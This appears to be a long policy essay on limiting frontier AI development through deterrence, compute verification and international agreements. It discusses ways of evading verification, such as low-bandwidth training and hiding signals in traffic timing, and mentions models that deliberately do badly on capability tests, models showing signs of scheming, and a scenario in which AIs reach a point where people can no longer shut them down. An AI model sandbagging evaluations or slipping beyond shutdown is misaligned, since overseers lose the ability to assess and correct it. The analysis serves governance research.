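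A rival would respond to a bid for dominance in increasingly harsh steps. It would start by spying on the developer's messages and staff, then secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each side would make these steps known in advance so that the other did not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Both would also put large data centres far from cities.

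There are good reasons to think that such projects are vulnerable. Data centres above ground can't withstand modern missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction. Spies could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in a phone or a messaging program. Training runs are also unpredictable enough that a developer might not realise somebody had sabotaged one.

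But vulnerability doesn't make the threat credible. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, it threatens to strike first at a country that hasn't attacked anyone and may have nuclear weapons. Suppose the state considers a rival's success as bad as a war. An attack is then worth making if

probability that the rival would otherwise succeed > probability that the attack starts a war ÷ probability that the attack stops the project

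The table applies this rule to three illustrative attacks.

| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of starting a war | How sure the attacker must be that the rival would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage of training | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Open cyberattack | 40% | 6% | 15% |
| Missile strike | 80% | 40% | 50% |

The attacker needs little evidence to justify secret sabotage, but has to be fairly sure before it uses missiles. A rival that understood this would take the threat of sabotage seriously and might gamble that the attacker would never use missiles.

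The attacker's confidence depends on whether it can observe the trigger. AI systems doing research use much the same chips and electricity as AI systems serving customers, so an observer can't tell them apart in satellite pictures. There may also be no clear moment to watch for, because AI takes over a company's research gradually and nobody has agreed on what share of automated research should make other countries feel threatened.

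False alarms make this worse. Suppose that one in twenty large projects is a bid for dominance, and that spies identify 90% of such bids but raise the alarm over 10% of harmless projects. Only about a third of the alarms would then be real. By the table's figures, that would justify an open cyberattack but not a missile strike. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2%, about 70% of the alarms would be real, and even the threat of a missile strike would be credible.

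Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a facility was building a dangerous model. They criticise a moratorium for its lack of verification, but the upper end of their own scale of threats needs verification too. The lower end is easier to defend, because a state can spy and sabotage without its rival's consent, and can try repeatedly. If each secret attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts would have a 67% chance of stopping a project and about a 5% risk of starting a war, a better trade-off than a missile strike.

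Repeated attempts take time, however. At one a month, a state could make only three during a takeoff of three and a half months, giving it a 49% chance of success. MAIM therefore works best if the takeoff is already slow. Sabotage would also be less effective against software than against machines. If a developer had copied its models and algorithms elsewhere, it could start again in any data centre it could still use.

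The stand-off is not meant to last for decades. The hope is that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, since a country that can show its data centres are harmless gives others less reason to attack them. The stand-off could then give way to an agreement, but MAIM does not specify how fast AI development should proceed under it.

### Gradual, or only later

A halt delays the transition without slowing it. AI is below the level that the halt's proponents consider dangerous when the halt begins, and stays there while it lasts. The transition would start after members lifted the restrictions. The proposed global project might then advance slowly, but its own rules would have to ensure this. If the halt collapsed instead, the takeoff could be faster than it would have been without one. The delay could still save many lives if researchers used it to solve alignment, because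 a fast takeoff is less dangerous when people know how to build systems they can trust.

Deterrence would also cause delay, but less predictably. States would attack to stop a rival from gaining a large lead, so two rivals advancing at the same pace might have little reason to attack each other, however fast they went. Fear of losing control of AI could still make one of them act, but only if its leaders took that danger seriously. Lifland's estimates suggest that American sabotage of Chinese projects could lengthen a takeoff from one year to two or three, but they assume that the United States uses its larger lead to slow down, which mutual sabotage wouldn't guarantee.

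The members of a joint project would decide how fast the transition goes. Joining together would remove one of their main reasons to hurry and put most of the relevant chips under one management, which could enforce a limit more easily than dozens of separate regulators. But the project could also produce the fastest takeoff of all. To make the transition gradual, its founders would have to write a capability ceiling, and a rule for raising it, into the charter before they handed over their chips.

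Plan A is the only one of these designs that sets a pace for AI development. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on it, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. AI would rise step by step to the level of top human experts over about five years, then stay at that level for five more. The slower pace would do more than delay development, because it would give institutions time to adapt to working systems and researchers time to learn from those systems' faults.

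The agreement controls AI only up to the level of the best human experts, and most of the distance to superintelligence lies beyond that. Alexander writes that AI starts an intelligence explosion soon after the handover in 2040, though he says this is only to keep the story moving and that the AIs could wait until 2100 if they needed to. By the time the explosion starts, people could no longer shut down all the AIs. The speed of the last and most dangerous stage would therefore depend on the AIs' judgement, and on whether people had been right to trust them.

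## Checking that limits are kept

Enforcing any agreement to limit AI requires knowing how many chips exist, where they are, what they are running, and what researchers have learned. The number of chips is the easiest to check, because they come from a handful of factories and inspectors can count them as they leave. Their location is harder to check because owners can move them. What they are running is harder still, because a chip can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, and it looks the same from outside. Knowledge is the hardest to check, because a better training method can fit in an email.

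*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, distinguishes what a state can find out alone from what it can learn only with the other side's help. Satellites and spies can find a large data centre or a new power station, but they can't reliably show which computations run inside. A state that wants others to believe it is keeping a limit therefore has to let them check.

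| Tool | What it can show | What it leaves open | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Smuggling and resale | Records exist, but rival states don't share them |
| Declared data centres | Where most chips should be | Undeclared sites | Satellites can find the largest sites |
| Inspectors on site | Whether the declared chips are there and stay there | What the chips are running | Could start at once, given access |
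| Measuring devices | Whether a site's traffic fits its declared work | Hidden signals and disguised training | Pilots on a few racks |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work happened as declared | Other work elsewhere, and whether the declared work is safe | One pilot under construction |

### From the factory to the data centre

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Under Plan A, the United States and China would both send inspectors to the factories, and buyers would need a government's permission to resell chips. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares this to how the United States tracks addictive medicines from factory to pharmacy. Some controls on chip sales already exist. In January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips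 to China, the Trump administration began requiring chip makers to check the identities of their customers and the physical security of their customers' customers.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. The AI Futures Project would start with the giant data centres and use the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to find the rest. It estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

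This figure is close to the pessimistic end of the project's own range. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's supplement on covert projects, which estimates with 80% confidence that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the deal begins. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75% of the 200 million that the scenario assumes for the start of 2029. But the estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips only a year in advance. The project's members say they disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

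Past smuggling is a reason for caution. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. If each was as powerful as an H100, 140,000 chips would have provided about 2.6% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. Under Plan A, smugglers would have to get past inspectors in both countries, which they didn't have to do in 2024. The world's stock of AI computing power is also growing so fast that those 140,000 chips would make up less than 0.1% of it by 2029. Chips that go missing in the last year or two before an agreement therefore matter most, and governments may already expect an agreement by then.

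Declaring data centres is a fairly small step because most chips are in large ones. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres hold about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress, with the other 1% in small servers and personal machines. This 1% is separate from the 1.5% that governments might fail to trace. Inspectors could ignore someone's laptop, but not a warehouse full of smuggled chips.

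*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could begin immediately if governments let them in. Chips might eventually report their own location instead. A trusted server would send a chip a question that only that chip could answer, then time the reply. If the answer came back within two milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 300 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But the owner might extract the chip's secret key and have another device answer in its place.

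Counting and locating chips doesn't show what they are being used for. *Article VII* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would at first require inspectors to watch each site continuously, or its chips to stay switched off, because remote monitoring isn't yet secure enough. Occasional visits wouldn't be enough because, as Kokotajlo points out, a company that knew the next inspection was a month away could use that month to race ahead.

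### What the chips are running

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims that a developer might have to prove: that its chips are serving customers and not training models, that they run only a particular model that has passed safety tests, or that a training run follows an agreed program and uses agreed data. The first claim is the easiest to check, and Plan A's initial pause depends on it.

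One way to check that a limit is kept doesn't require anyone to read the developer's data. When thousands of chips train a large model together, they constantly exchange updates, which takes far more traffic than customers' questions and answers. Engineers could remove the fast network between racks of chips and limit each rack to about 10 megabytes a second, which may be enough for serving customers. At that speed, a full update to a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would take about 28 hours to leave a rack, if each parameter took up one byte.

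Developers could respond with training methods designed for slow connections. One such method, used to train the open model Covenant-72B, compresses each update 146-fold and sends one only every 30 steps. If a rack used this method on a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps, it would train for five minutes and then need about 46 minutes to send the update. Training would be roughly ten times slower, but still possible. Nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of the leading models.

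How much the devices must slow forbidden training depends on how many chips are hidden. Suppose 1.5% of the world's chips are hidden and the devices slow forbidden training on the rest tenfold. Cheaters who controlled all the chips could then train at 11% of full speed. A hundredfold slowdown would reduce this to 2.5%, and a thousandfold slowdown to 1.6%. Once the slowdown exceeds about a hundredfold, governments would gain more by looking for hidden chips than by improving the devices.

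More precise checks have to examine the work itself, and neither country would trust the other's chips to report it honestly. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way around this:

1. Network taps on the cables record the traffic and turn it into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
2. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
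3. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random. The developer has to enter the matching data into a secure set of computers, and can't substitute harmless data because the hashes would no longer match.
4. These computers repeat the work and report the result in a form that both sides have agreed in advance, such as "match" or "no match".

A developer might still hide messages in the exact timing of its traffic, so some designs add a gateway that removes such signals. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping the secure computers disconnected from any outside network. It also considers a backup method, zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveal nothing else. These proofs still take a great deal of computing, and in one small experiment, producing a proof took over a million times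 as much as the work it covered. If inspectors asked for a proof of only one token in a billion, the proofs would use a tolerable 0.1% of the data centre's computing power, but long prompts could make that share far higher.

Inspectors could check a declared training run in much the same way. The developer would save the model at regular intervals and give the inspectors a hash of each saved version, along with hashes of the program and the training data. The inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the start of each, and compare the result with the version saved at the end. If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

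1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If one interval in a hundred is false, 300 checks give inspectors a 95% chance of catching the developer. If one in a thousand is false, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. In a run with 100,000 intervals, these checks repeat 0.3% and 3% of the work. An honest repeat can differ slightly from the original because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, but software can remove these differences. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that the fix slows its training by about 5%.

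A match shows that the declared run took place as described, but the developer could still have done other training elsewhere, and the declared run could still have been unsafe.

The same approach might distinguish training a model from running it for customers, without revealing the program. A model's answer depends on the finished model and the user's prompt, and even a million-token prompt is only about two megabytes. A training step also needs the current state of the partly trained model, which is 10 to 20 terabytes for a very large model, several million times as much. Inspectors could therefore limit the data and computing behind each piece of work. Researchers have proposed such a scheme, but others have only begun to look for ways to evade it.

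Nobody has yet built equipment that can do this for a whole data centre. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack holds a few dozen chips, while the largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes the results, including the failures. Some parts are clearly immature, such as a proposal to wipe each rack's memory regularly so that it can't build up a half-trained model. In an early test, wiping a single rack took about a day and left over 100 terabytes unwiped. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum design but are still finishing the technical papers.

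### How long it would take and what it would cost

The AI Futures Project thinks the equipment could be ready in one to two years. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Even if the largest cloud companies spent all $770 billion of this year's investment on data centres, monitoring would add between $0.8 billion and $7.7 billion, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

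Harack and colleagues are more cautious about timing. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, though they also write that "a few years" may be enough. They deliberately assume a hard case, in which developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules must cover even secret work by armies and intelligence agencies. Plan A makes the problem easier by having companies publish their research, so the devices have fewer secrets to protect.

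If serious work began now, the equipment would be ready by the end of 2028 on Plan A's estimate, shortly before the deal begins in the scenario. If the work took five years, it would finish at the end of 2031, well after training restarts in the scenario. Governments would then have to extend the initial pause or let developers train under weaker checks. Governments can reduce this risk by paying for the equipment before they agree on any limits. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing AI dialogue between the United States and China to prepare verification measures.

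Some activities might remain hard to check even after five years. Harack and colleagues think that by then states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. These weapons move around, and armed forces don't want rivals to examine them. An agreement could therefore control the data centre that trains a military model more easily than the drone that uses it.

### What researchers have learned

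Devices can show that a developer ran a certain experiment, but not what its researchers learned from it. Plan A therefore calls for "total research transparency". Companies would publish their training programs, designs and experimental results, and outsiders could run their own experiments. Customers' data would stay private and the finished models under guard. Logs of research activity would appear on a public website as the work happened, so rival companies and governments could see a dangerous experiment almost at once. Kokotajlo prefers this to relying on a few government auditors, who might not recognise a step towards superintelligence if a company presented it as harmless safety research.

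Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, supports the idea because METR had difficulty preparing a report on the risks at leading companies. It had to show in advance how the answer to each question would bear on a particular danger, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Companies' lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to remove. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the material. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the plans.

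With open research, outsiders could notice a danger that nobody had thought to ask about. They could apply a general principle, such as not training models to hide their reasoning, without writing a rule for every case. But Cotra thinks the proposal would be very hard to achieve, because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects governments to settle for outside auditors with more limited access, and thinks these auditors could still achieve a great deal.

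The main objection to open research is that it gives everyone access to dangerous methods. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader warns that somebody might discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another points out that people could use new methods to improve models they have already downloaded. The AI Futures Project accepts that any hidden project would get a new method immediately, so it wants regulators to favour improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or methods that work only with enormous computing power.

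The first reader would instead put Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, and forbid them to pass on what they saw. This would keep methods from the public but not from the two governments, which are the governments most able to hide a project. Each could then use an efficient method in secret.

Plan A's designers also expect publication to weaken the motive to race, but publication may not slow progress much. A company can still profit from being first, and researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations. In the same discussion, a podcast host reports that one of the designers agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

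Openness therefore makes declared projects safer, but it also makes hidden ones stronger. The case for openness is good if governments can find nearly all the chips, since a hidden project could then do little with what it read. The case is much weaker if they can't, or if algorithms improve so much that a few chips are enough.

### Protecting secrets and privacy

Companies and governments may refuse inspections that could reveal their secrets. A strict limit on how much data can leave the secure computers would protect models very well but would hardly protect ideas. At 1,000 bits a second, copying out a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but copying out a five-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 40 seconds. For ideas, the developer would have to trust the computers themselves, or both sides would have to wait until zero-knowledge proofs require less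 computation.

Monitoring also threatens the privacy of people who use AI. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that taps on the cables could let governments read most of what people ask AI systems, at a time when businesses and political campaigns may rely on AI for almost everything. Plan A would reserve some computing power for services that keep no record of conversations, but only 100,000 H100-equivalents would be fully guaranteed. The critique rightly adds that a government could easily drop this protection and keep the rest of the plan. Kokotajlo replies that Plan A could work with many more such services, and that power over AI would be even more concentrated under most of the alternatives. A system that gave inspectors only hashes would be safer, since they could read only the samples they selected, and perhaps not even those. But it wouldn't stop a government from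 demanding conversations directly from companies in its own country.

### Why computing power becomes a worse guide

All these tools measure computing power because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. As algorithms improve, though, the amount of computing behind a model becomes a worse guide to its abilities. If algorithms improve threefold a year and, as Alexander estimates, the price of computing power falls by 30% a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $700,000 in five years. That is probably too pessimistic, because some new algorithms help much less in small runs. Still, a limit that covers a few giant companies today could later have to cover thousands of smaller organisations.

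Ordinary phones and personal computers could eventually offer a way around the limits too. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one of today's leading models on them would take about 5–10% of all those in the world, too many to link together secretly. After five years of threefold annual improvement, it would take only 0.02–0.04%. Slow connections would still be a serious problem. The largest training run spread across separate locations has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, and it used specialised AI chips. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, Plan A would tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

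Inspectors can also misjudge a single model if they go by the computing power used to train it. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, and the small model will be more capable than inspectors would expect from its own training run. Governments could instead test what models can do, but a model may deliberately do badly on a test. Harack and colleagues list both problems among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models. Inspectors would therefore need to test models as well as count chips, and to lower the limits on computing power as algorithms improved.

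### The officials who read the evidence

Several independent checks can make a violation very hard to hide. If inspectors, network taps and whistleblowers would each miss it 20% of the time, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But this assumes somebody acts on the first alarm. If the same officials interpret every alarm and would rather not find a violation, adding checks helps much less.

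The people checking the limits could have strong reasons to ignore violations. Accusing the other side might destroy the agreement, and admitting a violation at home might cost a favoured company billions. In the hypothetical failures that Plan A describes, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies or approve a risky project because they want it to succeed.

The evidence will also often be ambiguous. A radar station can detect a missile launch, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the warning of a dangerous AI advance to a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that a launch has happened, or may have. In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Everyone can see the research, but they disagree about what it means. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents have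 to settle the matter by telephone.

Delay could be as harmful as dishonesty. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model seem slightly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Signs that models may be scheming appear only a month later, and the regulator needs another month to reach the president. The reader doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and trusts governments much more to control chips and factories.

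Open research would make it harder for officials to ignore a violation, because rival companies have the expertise to recognise it and a commercial reason to report it. But rivals would also have a reason to exaggerate, and a government would still have to decide whether to believe them.

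## Cheating, breakout and the collapse of an agreement

Officials have to act on a violation before it becomes irreversible, and under an AI agreement they might have less time to do so every year. As AI gets closer to superintelligence, a party that breaks the agreement has less work left to do and could gain more. Better algorithms also reduce the hardware it needs. A party that succeeds even once may become too powerful for anyone to punish. The agreement would therefore have to hold while the temptation to break it kept growing.

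### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who expect AI regulation to fail sometimes point out that the world did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examines how far that comparison holds, and Shulman and Armstrong later developed the answer in an outline for a book chapter.

Shulman and Armstrong argue that a small lead could matter much more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and France and China followed in 1960 and 1964. Keeping the early American monopoly would have been very expensive and killed many people. But if self-improving AI greatly accelerated research, a rival only a few months behind could have technology many generations older. They think a gap that wide might let the leader safely disarm even a nuclear power.

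Punishment might also come too late. When a state breaks a nuclear treaty, others can impose sanctions on it, but a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be able to ignore them.

Shulman and Armstrong also expected cheating to be harder to detect than with nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs rare materials and large specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. This part of the argument is weaker now that leading developers need enormous data centres and chips that inspectors can count at the factory. It would become stronger again if algorithms improved so much that a few ordinary computers were enough.

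However, the same dangers give states more reason to agree. The world can tolerate another nuclear power because deterrence has been stable and existing powers protect their allies, but AI capable of an intelligence explosion would endanger every state as soon as anyone developed it, because it could cause an accident or give its developer military dominance. Shulman and Armstrong conclude that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. They also suggest that early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage, which those powers could use to enforce safety rules and "go slow" from then on. This would solve the problem of cheating by ending the balance of power between rivals.

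### How long a hidden project would need

Breakout time is how long a party that cheats or withdraws needs to gain a dangerous lead. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 10% of the world's chips for three months, and a country has hidden 1.5% of them, the share that Plan A's designers think governments might fail to trace. The hidden project would need

3 × 10% ÷ 1.5% = 20 months

In the Plan A scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. A training run at 30% of the chips' theoretical speed would use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly a hundred times as many as xAI used to train Grok 4.

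Better algorithms would shorten the wait. If they became three times as efficient each year and the hidden project could use every improvement, it would finish after *t* months, where

*t* · 3^(*t*/12) = 20

The cheater's run would take about nine months. This estimate is optimistic for the cheater because it assumes that all the computing used the last month's methods. If each month's computing used only the methods known by then, the run would take about 11 months. If the project had to keep the method it started with, it would need at least about 17 months, including a wait for better methods before the run.

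The table applies the nine-month formula to other cases. It gives the hidden share and the size of the run relative to the world's stock of chips when the agreement begins.

| Share of chips hidden | Algorithms stop improving | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | Algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 months | 52 months | 27 months |
| 0.75% | 40 months | 20 months | 13 months |
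| 1.5% | 20 months | 13 months | 9 months |

Reducing the hidden share from 1.5% to 0.1% would make breakout take fifteen times as long if algorithms stopped improving, but only three times as long if they improved threefold a year. Finding hidden chips is therefore much more valuable when governments also slow the improvement of algorithms.

The calculation leaves out experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If experiments took three times as much compute as the final run, the 20 months would become 80, and the nine months would become 17. Published research could make some of those experiments unnecessary. The project might also avoid a full training run by starting from a model that was already close to the agreed ceiling.

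A longer project also gives others more chances to discover it. If intelligence agencies had a 2% chance of discovering a secret project each month, the project would have an 83% chance of staying secret for nine months, a 67% chance for 20 months and a 7% chance for 11 years.

Finally, one successful run may not provide a decisive lead. The cheater would have a more capable AI but only 1.5% of the original stock of chips to run it on, while everyone else would have the rest, plus any chips made since. The danger depends on how quickly the new AI could use its greater ability to develop better successors, more hardware or military power.

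### Plan A's own estimates

Scott Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A* that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to undergo an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. This is much longer than the nine-month breakout time because it covers the research needed to get from the start of the agreement to superintelligence, not just a single training run.

In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of Plan A's team estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The team assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes a takeoff about five times as fast. On that assumption, a takeoff that would have taken a leading company one year would take the covert project about 11 years.

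This result depends heavily on how much compute speeds up a takeoff. If a tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the same covert project would need less than three years. But the hardware that builds up under Plan A would then also be less dangerous if the agreement collapsed, because it would speed up the resulting takeoff less.

The team that designed the agreement thinks it is more likely to collapse openly than to be defeated by a covert project. They estimate around a 10% chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and around a 50% chance that the agreement would dissolve or seriously degrade by then. If both risks were constant over 11 years, they would be about 1% and 6% a year.

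In the scenario, a covert project isn't worthwhile because its chance of victory is less than 10%. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China would benefit from signing the deal and cheating even if the project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. This is a good reason for China to sign, but the deal would slow the United States just as much if China complied. Cheating would benefit China further only if the chance of success were worth the risk of being caught.

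The risk of exposure deters cheating only if the penalty is serious. Suppose a covert project has a 10% chance of victory and a 70% chance of exposure. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the country's loss from exposure would be at least a seventh of its gain from victory. If leaders expected victory to bring lasting control of the world, ordinary trade sanctions might not be enough to deter them. They would value victory less if they feared a catastrophe or believed that several other countries could soon follow.

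Participants in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post disagree about whether governments that feared AI would cheat. One expects that if the United States and China were worried enough to dismantle their chip industries, neither would want a secret project. Another replies that each could still gain power by building slightly more capable AI than the agreement allowed. Greater fear would lead them to set a lower limit, but they would still be tempted to exceed it slightly. The first participant answers that countries sometimes keep their promises even when breaking them would benefit them. Both could be right, because fear would probably deter a reckless dash to superintelligence more readily than small violations.

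Cheating might also become harder over time. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that AI's ability to enforce the agreement will be weak at first but grow significantly. If reliable lie detectors for people existed, a government would need an excuse for refusing to prove that it was keeping its promises. But these detectors do not exist yet, and leaders might refuse the tests for reasons unrelated to AI.

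The growth of legal hardware would help too. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so a hidden project with 1.5 million would have one forty-thousandth of the total. Other countries could use far more chips for defence. But a much more capable covert AI might find a way to use the world's abundant chips and robots for itself.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

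Plan A's remedy for the larger risk, a collapse of the agreement, is mutually assured compute destruction, in which a government that broke the agreement would lose the hardware it wanted to use. As Forethought describes it, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China's would be in Canada, where the United States could destroy them. Each side's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side.

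The chips built up under Plan A would leave little time to carry out this threat. A commenter on Forethought's post doubts that a takeoff in 2040 could last less than a day, because extra chips do not shorten a test that takes a week to produce a result. If research needed twenty such tests in a row, it would take at least twenty weeks, which would still give the other side only a few months to respond.

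If a takeoff lasted only days, the other side would have only days to detect the breach and destroy the data centres, and the defector could use its military to delay an attack. Involving more countries would complicate the response further. For example, if only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could break the agreement together instead.

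Forethought worries most that a government would choose not to carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would attack in return. By the same logic, if the United States broke the agreement, China would not destroy American data centres, for fear of losing its own in return.

China might have especially little reason to act. By 2040 in the scenario, it has 20% of the world's computing power and the United States has 35%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to its share of computing power before the deal. If both sides destroyed all the other chips, China would drop from more than half of the United States' computing power to a tenth of it, so it might prefer to join the race.

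*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises nearly the opposite concern, that China could gain by destroying both countries' data centres even if nobody had cheated, because its economy might depend less on AI chips than America's. This concern is about the damage to the two economies, whereas Forethought compares the computing power that would survive. Nobody knows which would matter more in 2040, so both governments might distrust the arrangement for different reasons.

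The other side would have to destroy the defector's chip factories and billions of robots as well as its data centres, because the defector could otherwise rebuild quickly. Forethought calculates that this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. It also points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips. Companies would resist the destruction of their factories far more strongly.

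The problem resembles one from the early nuclear age. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because it risked Armageddon. The United States later adopted "flexible response", which provided options short of all-out nuclear war. Governments could likewise begin by withholding messages from a small share of a defector's chips, and restore them if the defector returned to the agreement. This threat would be more credible than one of immediate destruction, but a gradual response is of little use against a takeoff that lasts days.

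Forethought suggests another solution, in which highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval. This would remove the temptation to hesitate, but also the chance to correct a mistake. If the system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have almost a 10% chance of destroying much of the economy by mistake within a decade. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford partly attributes the success of nuclear deterrence to the clear red line of a missile launch, which this system would lack.

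Vulnerable data centres could even encourage an attack. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, contrasts them with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike. A country whose missiles would survive can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. A country that expected to lose its data centres within hours might use them for a forbidden takeoff or strike the other side's data centres first. Friedman also objects that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own and might not agree to host such targets.

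One of Plan A's authors said in reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to give the agreement. The author thinks open research and mutual vulnerability would be significantly better than the present race, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case, and offered to adopt a better decision procedure if somebody proposed one. The critic answered that officials would be weighing a diffuse risk from AI against giving their greatest rival a definite power to cripple their economy.

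The threat of destroying compute could deter an obvious breach in the first years, when the economy would depend less on the exposed hardware and governments would have time to respond to a takeoff. The threat would become less credible as the hardware grew more valuable and the time to respond shrank. This is a strong reason to limit the build-up of chips instead of relying on governments to destroy them later.

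### What two weapons agreements show

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. Members can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Other governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force.

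The Soviet biological weapons program supports the instability objection, because a major power cheated on a huge scale and kept the secret for years. But the cheating did not give the Soviet Union dominance, and the treaty survived. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military value in biological ones. An unverified ban can last if its members don't think they need the weapon, but a ban on superintelligence couldn't rely on that.

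The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had much stronger checks. It limited the amount and purity of Iran's enriched uranium, and international inspectors monitored its nuclear sites. American officials estimated that under the agreement Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. That gave other countries more time to respond if Iran tried.

Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018 under a new president. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In 2023, an American official put its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, at about 12 days. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

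The inspections worked while the agreement lasted, but they could not make a later government want to keep it. Friedman argues that under Plan A, too, monitoring can show whether a party has broken a rule but gives that party no reason to accept the agreement after technology, leaders and relative power have changed.

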